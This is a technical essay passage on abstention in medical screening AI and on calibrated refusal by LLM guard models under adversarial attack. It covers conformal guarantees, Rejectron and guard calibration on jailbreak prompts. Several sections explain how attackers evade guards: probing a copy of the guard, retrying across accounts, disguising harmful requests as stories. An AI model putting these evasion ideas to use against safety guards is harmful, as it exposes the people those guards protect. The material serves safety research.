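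The model was certain about 38% of exams, so radiologists still read the other 62% or so. Recall and cancer detection rates for the whole programme hardly changed. For every 1,000 women, the combined strategy recalled 23.6 and detected 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for radiologists alone.

Cancer was slightly more common in the exams on which the model was certain (about 9.8 per 1,000) than in the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), so the model was not just certain about healthy exams. It ranked the certain exams more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the uncertain exams. Its sensitivity when certain was 85.4%, slightly below the 88.9% for two radiologists. The model confidently cleared one of the cancers that screening had found. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive cancer that may never become dangerous, and one of the two original radiologists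 had also judged that breast normal.

Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. They lose little from this because they receive the usual human reading. People whose requests were harder to judge would lose much more if a chatbot refused whenever it was uncertain.

In a larger Norwegian study, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, letting AI clear every exam with a score of 1 to 5 would have spared radiologists 55,150 of 99,489 exams. Those exams included 15 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found, so AI would have been wrong on about 0.03% of the exams it cleared but missed 2.2% of the cancers. Clearing scores of up to 7 would have spared radiologists 70.8% of exams and missed 3.1% of the cancers. The selective risk is low because cancers are rare, even though the share of cancers missed is much higher, and the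 same can happen with rare harmful requests.

### Simulations and trials

All these results come from retrospective simulations, in which researchers took old exams with known outcomes and calculated what would have happened if AI had decided some of them. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the CoDoC research as "purely theoretical". Such simulations typically assume that clinicians would judge the deferred exams as they did when they read every exam. The results also depend on the programme. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom expected different numbers in other countries, such as the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each exam.

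Trials have tested related designs. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the closest one, a Spanish trial with 31,301 women. Two radiologists read every exam in the usual way. In a parallel process, AI classified each exam as low risk or not. Low-risk exams counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Because both processes covered the same women, the researchers could compare them directly.

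The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of detected cancers from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, so it failed the trial's test that recall should not get appreciably worse. The trial is prospective evidence that AI can clear exams alone, but the AI never recalled anyone by itself. It selected exams by cancer risk, and the trial did not test a separate measure of uncertainty. The higher detection rate does not show that clearing exams was harmless, because the extra cancers may have come from the AI support on the exams that radiologists read.

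*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the best-known Swedish trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read an exam, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist read every exam, so the trial did not test abstention. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of exams went to a single reader, and the workload fell by 44%.

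Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to establish that AI support was not appreciably worse. The trial is strong evidence that a risk score can direct human attention, but it cannot show what happens when no human reviews a case.

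*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes *ScreenTrustCAD*, a trial that compared AI and radiologists more directly. AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04. The AI judged every exam, so this trial did not test abstention either. The review advises against averaging such trials because they addressed different questions.

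### Confident mistakes

Deferring uncertain cases protects patients only from mistakes that the model is uncertain about. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with images from inside the digestive tract. They trained five networks to recognize abnormal images, averaged the networks' probabilities, and ranked images by entropy, which is highest when the average is near 50%.

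When the test images were a random sample from the same collection as the training images, the AUROC was 0.994, and the most confident quarter of the verdicts were all correct. The team then trained the networks on 837 images with the same pixel dimensions and tested them on 5,909 images with other dimensions. The AUROC dropped to 0.723. The small training set probably caused some of that drop, and image size may correlate with equipment or type of disease, so the test does not isolate the effect of resolution.

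Keeping only the most confident 25% of verdicts raised accuracy from 0.683 to 0.852. Specificity among those verdicts was 0.985, but sensitivity was only 0.611, meaning the model missed almost four in ten abnormalities. These rates imply that the confident quarter, about 1,480 images, contained roughly 200 missed abnormalities and only about 15 false alarms. Sensitivity was still better than for the full set of images, where it was below 0.5. But a hospital that looked only at accuracy could overlook the missed abnormalities and conclude that the confident verdicts were fairly safe.

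Entropy also became less informative under the shift. In the random test, it averaged 0.095 for correct verdicts and 0.509 for wrong ones. After the shift, the averages were 0.290 and 0.406, and a wrong verdict had higher entropy than a correct one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Temperature scaling on some of the new images reduced ECE from 0.172 to 0.036 but left the AUROC unchanged. Because it doesn't reorder the images, the confident quarter would contain the same 200 misses.

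Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues recommend choosing the coverage so that sensitivity stays above a minimum on labelled images from the site where the system will be used. A hospital with new equipment can collect such images, but a developer cannot collect examples of attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Abstention can also miss most errors without any deliberate shift. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a classifier that assigns brain scans to one of three tumour types or to "no tumour". It was wrong on 34 of 1,000 images. A rule that combined confidence and entropy withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong, whereas 18 chosen at random would have included fewer than one error on average. But the other 22 errors remained, and selective risk fell only from 3.4% to 2.2%. Even a perfect ranking would have left 16 errors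 at this coverage, so catching those would have required withholding more predictions.

Nobody can tell how much lower, because the study did not keep the probabilities for individual images. Its data are compatible with an uncertainty score that ranks errors almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.996) and with one that ranks them worse than chance (0.351). There is also no record of which images were used to set the thresholds, so the results could be too favourable. In most of the errors, the classifier confused one type of tumour with another. It called only one of 860 tumour images tumour-free, so 12 out of 34 is weak evidence of its ability to catch the most serious kind of mistake.

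### How clinicians react to a withheld prediction

When a model abstains, someone else has to decide, and the abstention may affect how they do so. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. For each patient, they rated how likely each condition was and chose treatments.

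Each clinician first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. For the second group, the words "the model defers to you" replaced 28 predictions that the researchers had picked by hand because only about 10% of them were correct. The study therefore tested how people respond to nearly ideal abstention, which a real uncertainty score would not achieve.

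The table gives the results for those 28 predictions. A false positive is a diagnosis of a condition the patient did not have, and a false negative is a missed diagnosis.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought accuracy almost back to its original level, but the mix of errors changed. Clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI, though only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this. Clinicians also saw the model's predictions for the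 patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention to those conditions.

The comparison with no AI is weaker than the one between the two groups because everyone judged the cases without AI first, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the task could explain part of the difference. The cases were also part of an online survey, with no real patients at risk. Still, the finding casts doubt on the simulations' assumption that a clinician reads a deferred case as if the AI did not exist. Someone reviewing requests to a chatbot could make the same mistake and read a guard's abstention as mild reassurance. Total accuracy would not reveal this, so a test of human review should count missed harmful requests and false refusals separately.

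### Comparing diagnosis with refusal

The statistical lessons also apply to refusal. Like a diagnostic model, a guard model needs a score that ranks its errors above its correct verdicts, and it trades coverage for a lower error rate. The circumstances of refusal are much less similar to those that make deferral work in a clinic.

| | Breast cancer screening | Refusing harmful requests | Does the analogy hold? |
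|---|---|---|---|
| Do cases adapt to the system? | No, though equipment and patients change | Yes, attackers can reword a request after a refusal | No |
| Does an expert receive the withheld case? | Yes, a radiologist who can order more tests | Often not, so the system must answer or refuse | Only where the developer provides review |
| Does anyone learn the truth later? | Usually, from biopsies and years of follow-up | Rarely | No |
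| How common is the target? | About 1 in 100 exams | Depends on the definition, and can be far rarer | Partly |
| Does harm average over cases? | Yes, a miss harms one patient | Often, but one miss could harm many people | For ordinary harms |

The most important difference is that attackers adapt. In the endoscopy test with unfamiliar images, the networks missed roughly 200 abnormalities with high confidence, even though nobody was searching for images they would get wrong. Missing one tumour doesn't make the next one easier to miss, but a jailbreak that works once can be reused and shared, so the proportion of harmful requests missed can rise quickly after an attacker finds a blind spot.

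Medical screening and chatbots differ in how much work referring a case to an expert creates, as well as in the expert's skill. Radiologists in a screening programme already read every exam, so each exam that AI decides alone saves work, and a system that refers 62% of cases to them is a success. Nobody reads a chatbot's requests by default, so referring just 1% of a million requests creates 10,000 reviews. A woman being screened can also wait some days for a result and come back for a better image, while a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds. Finally, the patient wants the radiologist to find the truth, whereas an attacker will answer a follow-up question with whatever is most likely to get the request approved.

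CoDoC's method requires a record of when the clinician was wrong, which took up to 39 months of follow-up in the British data. For refusals, a developer usually has a reviewer's verdict but no record of what the user did. Treating that verdict as the truth would make the reviewer right by definition. The term $f(z,\text{clear}\mid\text{cancer})$ would then be zero at every score, the advantage of following the model could never be positive, and CoDoC would defer to the reviewer in every case where the two might disagree. A second panel of judges could supply independent labels, but these would describe policy violations, not actual harm. Screening has a milder form of this problem, since some of the cancers it finds would never have hurt anyone.

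Harmful requests resemble cancers in screening in that both are rare, and most women whom a screening programme recalls do not have cancer. In early results from the Swedish trial, about 28% of those recalled with AI support did. Programmes accept this because a recall leads to further tests, whereas a refusal usually ends the matter. With the same accuracy, a much smaller share of flags is correct when the target is rarer. The trial's sensitivity of 80.5% and specificity of 98.5% give a likelihood ratio of about 54. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and a harmful answer were 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the ratio would have to be about twice as high to justify refusing a flagged request.

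Test sets can hide this problem in both fields. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that an uncertainty-aware system for mammograms had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning 94.6% of the exams it called normal were free of cancer. In an ordinary screening programme, a system that called every exam normal would have a negative predictive value of about 99%. The test set must therefore have had a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, much as safety benchmarks have a much higher proportion of harmful prompts than real traffic does.

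It is fair to judge a screening programme by averages, because a cancer missed in one woman is about as bad as a cancer missed in another. One more detected cancer per 1,000 women in the Spanish trial could therefore count as an improvement even if the AI had cleared some cancers that radiologists would have found. Averages also suit requests for insulting messages or petty scams, where each answer does limited damage. But they are unsuitable for requests for help with a biological weapon, because a single answer could do more damage than all the others combined, and an error rate measured over thousands of ordinary cases is almost no evidence of how the system would handle such a request.

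## What the guarantees lose when an adversary picks the inputs

A guarantee that a guard will block 95% of harmful requests applies to requests that resemble the calibration cases, and attackers have a reason to send different ones. Whether calibration measured beforehand carries over into use (premise 3) depends on how the attacks change and whether a developer can correct for the change. Several corrections exist, but each needs information about attacks that is hard to get.

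### The step that needs exchangeability

The conformal procedure sets its threshold at the $k$-th lowest of $n$ calibration scores and blocks every request that scores at or below it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) rewrites the proof of the procedure's guarantee to show that it uses exchangeability in only one step. If we know all $n+1$ scores but not which one belongs to the new request, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one, and the rest of the proof is counting.

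With 99 calibration attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new attack gets through if it ranks among the top five of the 100 scores, which has a 5% chance under exchangeability. An attacker who knows the score function and the threshold can choose a request that scores above the threshold, which raises the chance to 100%. Of the 99 calibration attacks, 95 still score at or below the threshold, but we can no longer infer from them how the new attack will score.

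An attacker can break the exchangeability assumption without inventing a new kind of attack. If they draft attacks exactly as the red team did but send only those that get past a copy of the guard, the attacks they send are not exchangeable with the calibration attacks, even though the drafts were. An attacker without a copy can get the same information more slowly from the live system's refusals.

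### A new mix, new attacks and optimized attacks

The mildest change is a new mix of familiar attacks. Suppose 90% of the calibration attacks concern weapons and 10% concern fraud, and the guard blocks 99% of the weapons requests and 60% of the fraud requests. It then blocks 95.1% overall. If fraud grows to half of all attacks, the guard blocks only 79.5%, even though the attacks within each topic have not changed.

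New attacks, such as those using a technique invented after calibration, could not have appeared in the calibration set. The calibration scores carry no information about them, so the guard might block all of them or none. Conf-Guard's guarantee mostly held in a test on unseen strategies, but nothing in the theorem implied that it would.

Attackers adjust optimized attacks until they score as safe. The defence itself causes this shift in inputs, so a developer who corrects the threshold gives attackers a reason to adjust again. Even a correction that is accurate for last month's attacks can be wrong for the next one.

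### Repeated attempts

Even if the guarantee holds for every attempt, an attacker can try more than once. If the guard blocks each attempt with probability 0.95 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Repeated attempts can succeed less often or more often than independence would predict. A guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block an exact repeat of a blocked request, and an attacker whose topic is easy to recognize may fail every time. But an attacker can also learn from a refusal what not to try again. The table shows how much this matters when a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, as it does in every row.

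| How the attempts are related | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts by one person have the same outcome | 5% | 5% |
| The attempts are independent | 64% | 14% |
| One of 20 methods works, and the attacker tries each once in random order | 100% | 15% |

The last column shows the chance of success per account if a provider closed accounts after three blocked requests. In these examples, it would fall to about 15% at most. But an attacker could still make 20 attempts with seven accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones. Attackers who share what they learn can also get around a limit on each person.

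Such limits affect harmless users too. With a false refusal rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about an 8% chance of at least three refusals, if the refusals are independent. A toxicologist whose requests all look suspicious for the same reason would reach the limit much sooner. A limit that counts only recent refusals would be fairer to both users, but an attacker could wait for earlier refusals to stop counting.

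The alternative is a stricter guard, which must block each attempt with probability 99.74% to keep the chance of any success in 20 independent attempts down to 5%. At that level, the conformal procedure needs at least 390 calibration attacks to set a threshold that doesn't block everything.

An adversary needs the 20 attempts only to find one error. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that the adversary can then repeat it.

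### Reweighting the calibration cases

A developer can correct for a new mix by giving more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. Tibshirani and colleagues use the likelihood ratio $w(x)$, which is how many times as common an input $x$ is in use as in the calibration data. For a new request $x$, calibration case $i$ receives the weight

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_n)+w(x)}.$$

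The threshold is the lowest score such that the calibration attacks scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least $\gamma$, the share of attacks that the system must block. If all the calibration attacks together weigh less than $\gamma$, the threshold is infinite and the system blocks the request. Equal weights give the ordinary conformal procedure.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with a change in the sizes of two groups, like the one in the weapons and fraud example. In that example, fraud requests rose from 10% to 50% of attacks, so each gets a weight of 5, while each weapons request gets 0.56. The reweighted threshold again blocks 95% of attacks, but it rests on less evidence, because the effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) falls from 1,000 calibration attacks to about 360.

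Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. For each measurement, they predicted a range meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, the ranges from ordinary conformal prediction contained the true level 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, reweighting raised this to 90.8% with the true likelihood ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

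Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. They didn't need labels for the new inputs, because the calibration set covered inputs of every kind. But a threshold calibrated on attacks alone requires the ratio among attacks, so a developer would first have to collect a representative sample of the attacks now in use, including those that got through. The estimates can also be unstable. One type of classifier gave about 2% of inputs a 100% probability of being new, which makes the ratio infinite, so they capped the probability at 99%. Their data had only five features, far fewer than a useful description of a text prompt would need.

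Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of attack in use could have occurred in the calibration data. A new technique fails this condition. When overlap is close to failing, some requests have very large weights. With 1,000 calibration attacks that have an average weight of 1 and a target of 95%, the formula gives any request with a weight above about 53 an infinite threshold. The system would therefore block all very unfamiliar requests if the developer knew their weights were that high, but the developer does not know this.

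Smaller ratios also weaken the guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere, so the region must have grown from roughly 0.05% of cases to 1%. For any bound that scales with the largest ratio, the calibration set is then effectively 21 times smaller, even though 99% of cases have hardly changed. Optimized attacks are the worst case, because an attacker concentrates on the few requests that score as safe and switches to others once the developer has measured the new ratios.

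### Adjusting the threshold as errors appear

Another approach makes no assumption about how the inputs change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every case. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attacks that the developer will accept missing, and $\alpha_t$ the share that the system currently aims to miss. If $\text{err}_t$ is 1 when attack $t$ gets through and 0 when the system blocks it, the update is

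$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the system reacts. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\eta=0.005$, the value in their experiments, each missed attack lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.475 percentage points, which makes the threshold stricter. Each blocked attack raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.025 points. One miss therefore offsets 19 blocks, so $\alpha_t$ stays level when one attack in 20, or 5%, is missed.

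The guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks at all, including one that an adversary chooses:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

If $\alpha_1=5\%$, the average miss rate over 10,000 attacks must lie within 1.9 percentage points of 5%. This is because $\alpha_t$ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the system blocks everything, so it cannot miss the next attack and $\alpha_t$ must rise. Above 1, it blocks nothing, so it misses the next attack and $\alpha_t$ must fall. The steps up and down must therefore nearly cancel, which requires about one attack in 20 to get through.

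Gibbs and Candès applied the adaptive method to daily stock prices to predict a range for the next day's volatility. They show four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed method clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed method's ranges missed the actual volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's error rate stayed within the variation expected from chance. Stock prices can change abruptly, but they aren't chosen to make the prediction fail, as an adversary's inputs would be.

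The system could satisfy this guarantee and still give an attacker every answer they want. If the attacker sends 19 crude attacks for each serious one, the system can block all the crude ones, miss all the serious ones and have a miss rate of exactly 5%. An attacker could also use the adjustment to make the system refuse other users. Starting from $\alpha_t=5\%$, 11 successful attacks in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the system then refuses everyone until it has blocked enough further attacks to bring $\alpha_t$ back up.

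A more basic problem is that the method needs feedback. In the stock market, the true volatility is known a day later, but a developer often never learns that an answer was harmful. Counting undetected misses as blocks would be dangerous because each one would loosen the threshold. After 200 of them, $\alpha_t$ would double from 5% to 10%.

Later work only partly addresses the averaging problem. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift in advance, but it still learns from observed outcomes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a very tight long-run guarantee makes the system worse when the attacks don't change. With an ideal fixed threshold, 10,000 independent attacks would produce 500 misses, give or take about 22. A method that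 forces the count closer to 500 has to keep moving the threshold away from its ideal value. Gui and colleagues prove that a limit on the average error can shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, but no faster, without slowing how quickly the method learns the right threshold. With a fixed step size, adaptive conformal inference enforces a limit that shrinks like $1/T$, so its threshold keeps fluctuating even if the attacks never change.

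### Rejecting what the training data cannot settle

Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary choose the test inputs freely and ask what a classifier can promise if it may withhold verdicts. The learner starts with $n$ labelled examples from an ordinary source $P$ and trains a classifier $h$. An adversary who knows the classifier, the training data and the learner's algorithm then chooses $n$ test inputs. The learner sees these inputs without labels and decides which ones to accept and which to reject. (For a guard without human review, rejecting an input would normally mean refusing the request.)

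Their setting is called PQ learning, after the source of ordinary inputs $P$ and the source of test inputs $Q$. It limits two quantities:

- **Errors on test inputs:** the share of test inputs that the classifier accepts and labels wrongly.
- **Rejections of ordinary inputs:** the share of fresh inputs from $P$ that it would reject.

The learner could not guarantee a limit on how many test inputs it rejects, because the adversary could make all of them unrecognizable. But without any limit on rejections, the learner could avoid errors by rejecting everything.

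The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for other rules that explain the training data equally well but disagree with $h$ about the test inputs:

1. Train $h$ to make as few errors as possible on the labelled examples, and accept all inputs to begin with.
2. Among all candidate rules, find the rule $c$ with the highest value of (share of test inputs that are still accepted and that $c$ labels differently from $h$) $-\,(n+1)\,\times$ (share of training inputs that $c$ labels differently from $h$).
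3. If this value is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.

Because of the factor $n+1$, one disagreement on the training data outweighs any number of disagreements on the test inputs. Suppose a tenth of the test inputs use a format that appears nowhere in the training data. Some candidate rule may agree with $h$ on every training example and give the opposite label to every input in that format. The training data do not show which of the two is right, so Rejectron then rejects every input in that format, including harmless requests.

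The limit on errors follows from one observation. If some candidate rule labels every input correctly, that rule also agrees with $h$ on all the training data. Had $h$ been wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, counting only accepted ones, the correct rule would have disagreed with it that often, and the algorithm would have had to continue. The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and a region built from so few rules is unlikely to miss every training input yet contain many fresh inputs from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

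$$\text{errors}\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{rejections}\le\frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2 2n+\log_2\frac1\delta\right).$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the rules are. If $d=10$ and $n$ is a million, the developer can limit both quantities to about 2%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on images of eight handwritten letters. For each letter, an adversary found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly altered. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier whose rejection rule is set without using the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% in the adversarial test. The simplified algorithm kept both errors and rejections low at a suitable threshold, because it could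 compare the test inputs with the training data and detect thousands of near-identical images. An attacker who used each error only once would be much harder to detect.

### What this is worth for refusals

As with selective risk, a 2% limit on errors means little if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, because a guard could miss every harmful request and stay within it. A useful limit might be one error in 100,000 requests, which is equal to a tenth of the harmful ones. With $d=10$ and up to 5% of ordinary requests rejected, the formula requires about 1.25 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs. Large neural networks have a far higher $d$, so the formula gives no meaningful limit for any realistic amount of data.

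The method also assumes that one of the candidate rules labels every input correctly, both in training and in use. A request's text cannot reveal its sender's intent, so for refusals the label would have to be something like whether the request violates a policy, and the policy would have to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections will both be below 5%.

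Another difficulty is that the algorithm must wait for a batch of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image platform could run it daily and remove offensive images afterwards. A chatbot cannot take back an answer that someone has read, though a developer could use the daily result to find a spreading attack and block it the next day.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get better limits by charging a fixed cost for each abstention, as Chow did. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses the abstentions that make the worst possible total loss as small as it can be. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $C$, the expected loss per test input is at most

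$$C\,D(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where $D(P,Q)$ measures how far the two sources differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. A similar limit holds when an adversary alters the test inputs, with the altered share in place of $D$. For $d=10$ and a million examples, the second term is only about 0.04%. The developer does nearly as well as if somebody had pointed out the altered inputs. The first term is the price of abstaining on them, and it falls on harmless unfamiliar requests as well as on attacks. Kalai and Kanade keep the requirements for a correct candidate rule and a batch of unlabelled inputs.

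Even with enough data, the search for disagreeing rules can take too long. For arbitrary data, researchers believe it takes exponential time even for linear rules, which classify inputs by adding up weighted features. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithms whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows. They repeatedly find and remove regions where nearly all the test inputs are outliers. They work for linear rules, small decision trees and a few other simple classes, but they need ordinary inputs to follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian, and there is no reason to expect that of ordinary text requests. The same techniques improve a cruder method that rejects the entire test set when it detects a shift. Earlier versions could reject it after a tiny shift, while the new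 ones tolerate a moderate shift.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A chatbot guard usually has to judge each request before the next one arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of others. Every wrong verdict counts as an error, as does every abstention on an ordinary input. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, which suits refusals, since refusing an attack does no harm. After each input, the learner receives the correct label but no indication of whether the adversary inserted the input.

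If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the total number of wrong verdicts and abstentions that count against it grows only as $d^2\log T$ over $T$ inputs, however many of them the adversary inserts. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the proofs and extends the approach to noisy labels for one simple class of rules.

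*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) lowered the limit on mistakes to order $d\log T$. Its learner keeps track of all the rules that fit the labels so far and measures how much they disagree. For each new input, it calculates how much disagreement would remain after each possible label. If both amounts are large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more disagreement, so that a mistake removes at least a quarter of the total. With $d=10$ and a million inputs, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on two ordinary inputs on average.

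A limit of 480 mistakes is still no help if only 100 of the million requests are harmful. The limit becomes more useful over time because it grows slowly. At the same rate, a billion requests would include 100,000 harmful ones, and the learner would make at most 720 mistakes.

A developer doesn't know the exact distribution of ordinary requests, particularly when the available traffic already contains attacks. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner without this knowledge can still limit mistakes to order $\sqrt T$ and charged abstentions to order $d\sqrt T$ over $T$ inputs. For $d=10$ and a million inputs, this is roughly 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions, leaving out constant factors. They prove that no learner can do substantially better for every class of rules. These limits apply only if the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. If the adversary reacts to the learner,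 the limits contain extra terms that can far exceed the number of inputs. With linear rules on ten features and a million inputs, the extra term is about $5\times10^{10}$ before constants.

Refusals again meet the feedback condition least well. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and finds out moments later whether it was right. They also cover learners that don't see the label after abstaining, but these learners must still see it after every prediction. A guard that lets a request through seldom finds out whether the request was harmful.

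*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to decisions with many steps, such as driving a car or holding a long conversation. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns from an expert's recorded actions in a training environment and from records of the situations, but not the actions, that the expert went through in a new environment. It then selects a few alternative policies that also match the expert's recorded actions. The system continues as long as all the alternatives agree with its own policy, and stops or hands over to the expert at the first serious disagreement.

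Goel, Pei and Wang tested a practical approximation in five simulated tasks and measured how much of the gap between the system and the expert it closed in the new environment. It closed 99.8% of the gap for balancing a pendulum that had become 40% heavier and 51% for a walking robot with weaker motors. In the training environments, the system handed over to the expert in only 1.6% to 6.2% of episodes. When the change was a single shove to the robot at the start, handing over closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed looked familiar. An attack that leads a conversation through ordinary-looking steps could go undetected for the same reason.

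### Who is promised few refusals

These results let a developer promise few errors on unfamiliar inputs, but only because the system may refuse those inputs. The promise of few refusals covers ordinary users alone, and "ordinary" means similar to the training data, not harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues give the general relation:

$$\text{rejections in use}\le\text{rejections of ordinary inputs}+D(P,Q).$$

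Suppose a guard rejects 2% of ordinary requests, and a chatbot then launches in a new country whose users make up 20% of traffic. If their requests are unlike anything in the training data, the limit on rejections rises to 22%, and the guard could refuse all of their requests without violating any guarantee. In the sequential setting, these refusals would carry no penalty, because the calculation treats the requests like inputs that an adversary inserted.

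The protection weakens gradually for people who are rare, rather than absent, in the training data. If a kind of request is five times as common in use as in training, it can contribute to rejections at up to five times the ordinary rate without violating the guarantee. SeqRejectron has the same weakness, since a large enough change in the environment can make it stop in nearly every episode.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections can fall more heavily on some groups than others, and recommend collecting more diverse training data where possible, even if it costs more. Once a developer has gathered and labelled requests from the new country, the limit for ordinary users also covers people there. Until then, the developer has to either refuse their requests or answer them without a guarantee for the guard.

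## Whether confidence scores stay calibrated under attack

Calibrated refusal needs a harm score that stays informative when people choose inputs to defeat it (premise 4). Jailbreaks in readable language are an easier test than ciphers, which hide the request from the guard.

### Guard models on jailbreak prompts

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Newer guards now exist, so their results serve as a baseline. In this study, a guard's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label, "safe" or "unsafe", so it is never below 50%.

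Even without attacks, calibration was poor. The best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. On WildGuardMix, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had more than 90% confidence. The Llama Guard models erred there mainly by failing to flag harmful content. The first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

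Liu and colleagues then tested the guards on 602 jailbreak prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and the responses those prompts produced. On the prompts, the six guards that can judge prompts had an ECE between 34.9% and 69.3%, with an average of 50.8%. On the responses, the same six averaged about 20%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses. A disguised request for a poison recipe may look like a short story, but a response that complies still has to contain the recipe.

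The guard models' calibration when classifying responses varied with the model that wrote them. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9% for responses from Qwen and 37% for those from Koala, but with only about 60 responses from each, chance alone could produce a sizeable ECE. The attacks targeted chat models rather than the guards, so an attacker who adapted to the guards could make their calibration worse.

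### Too confident or not confident enough

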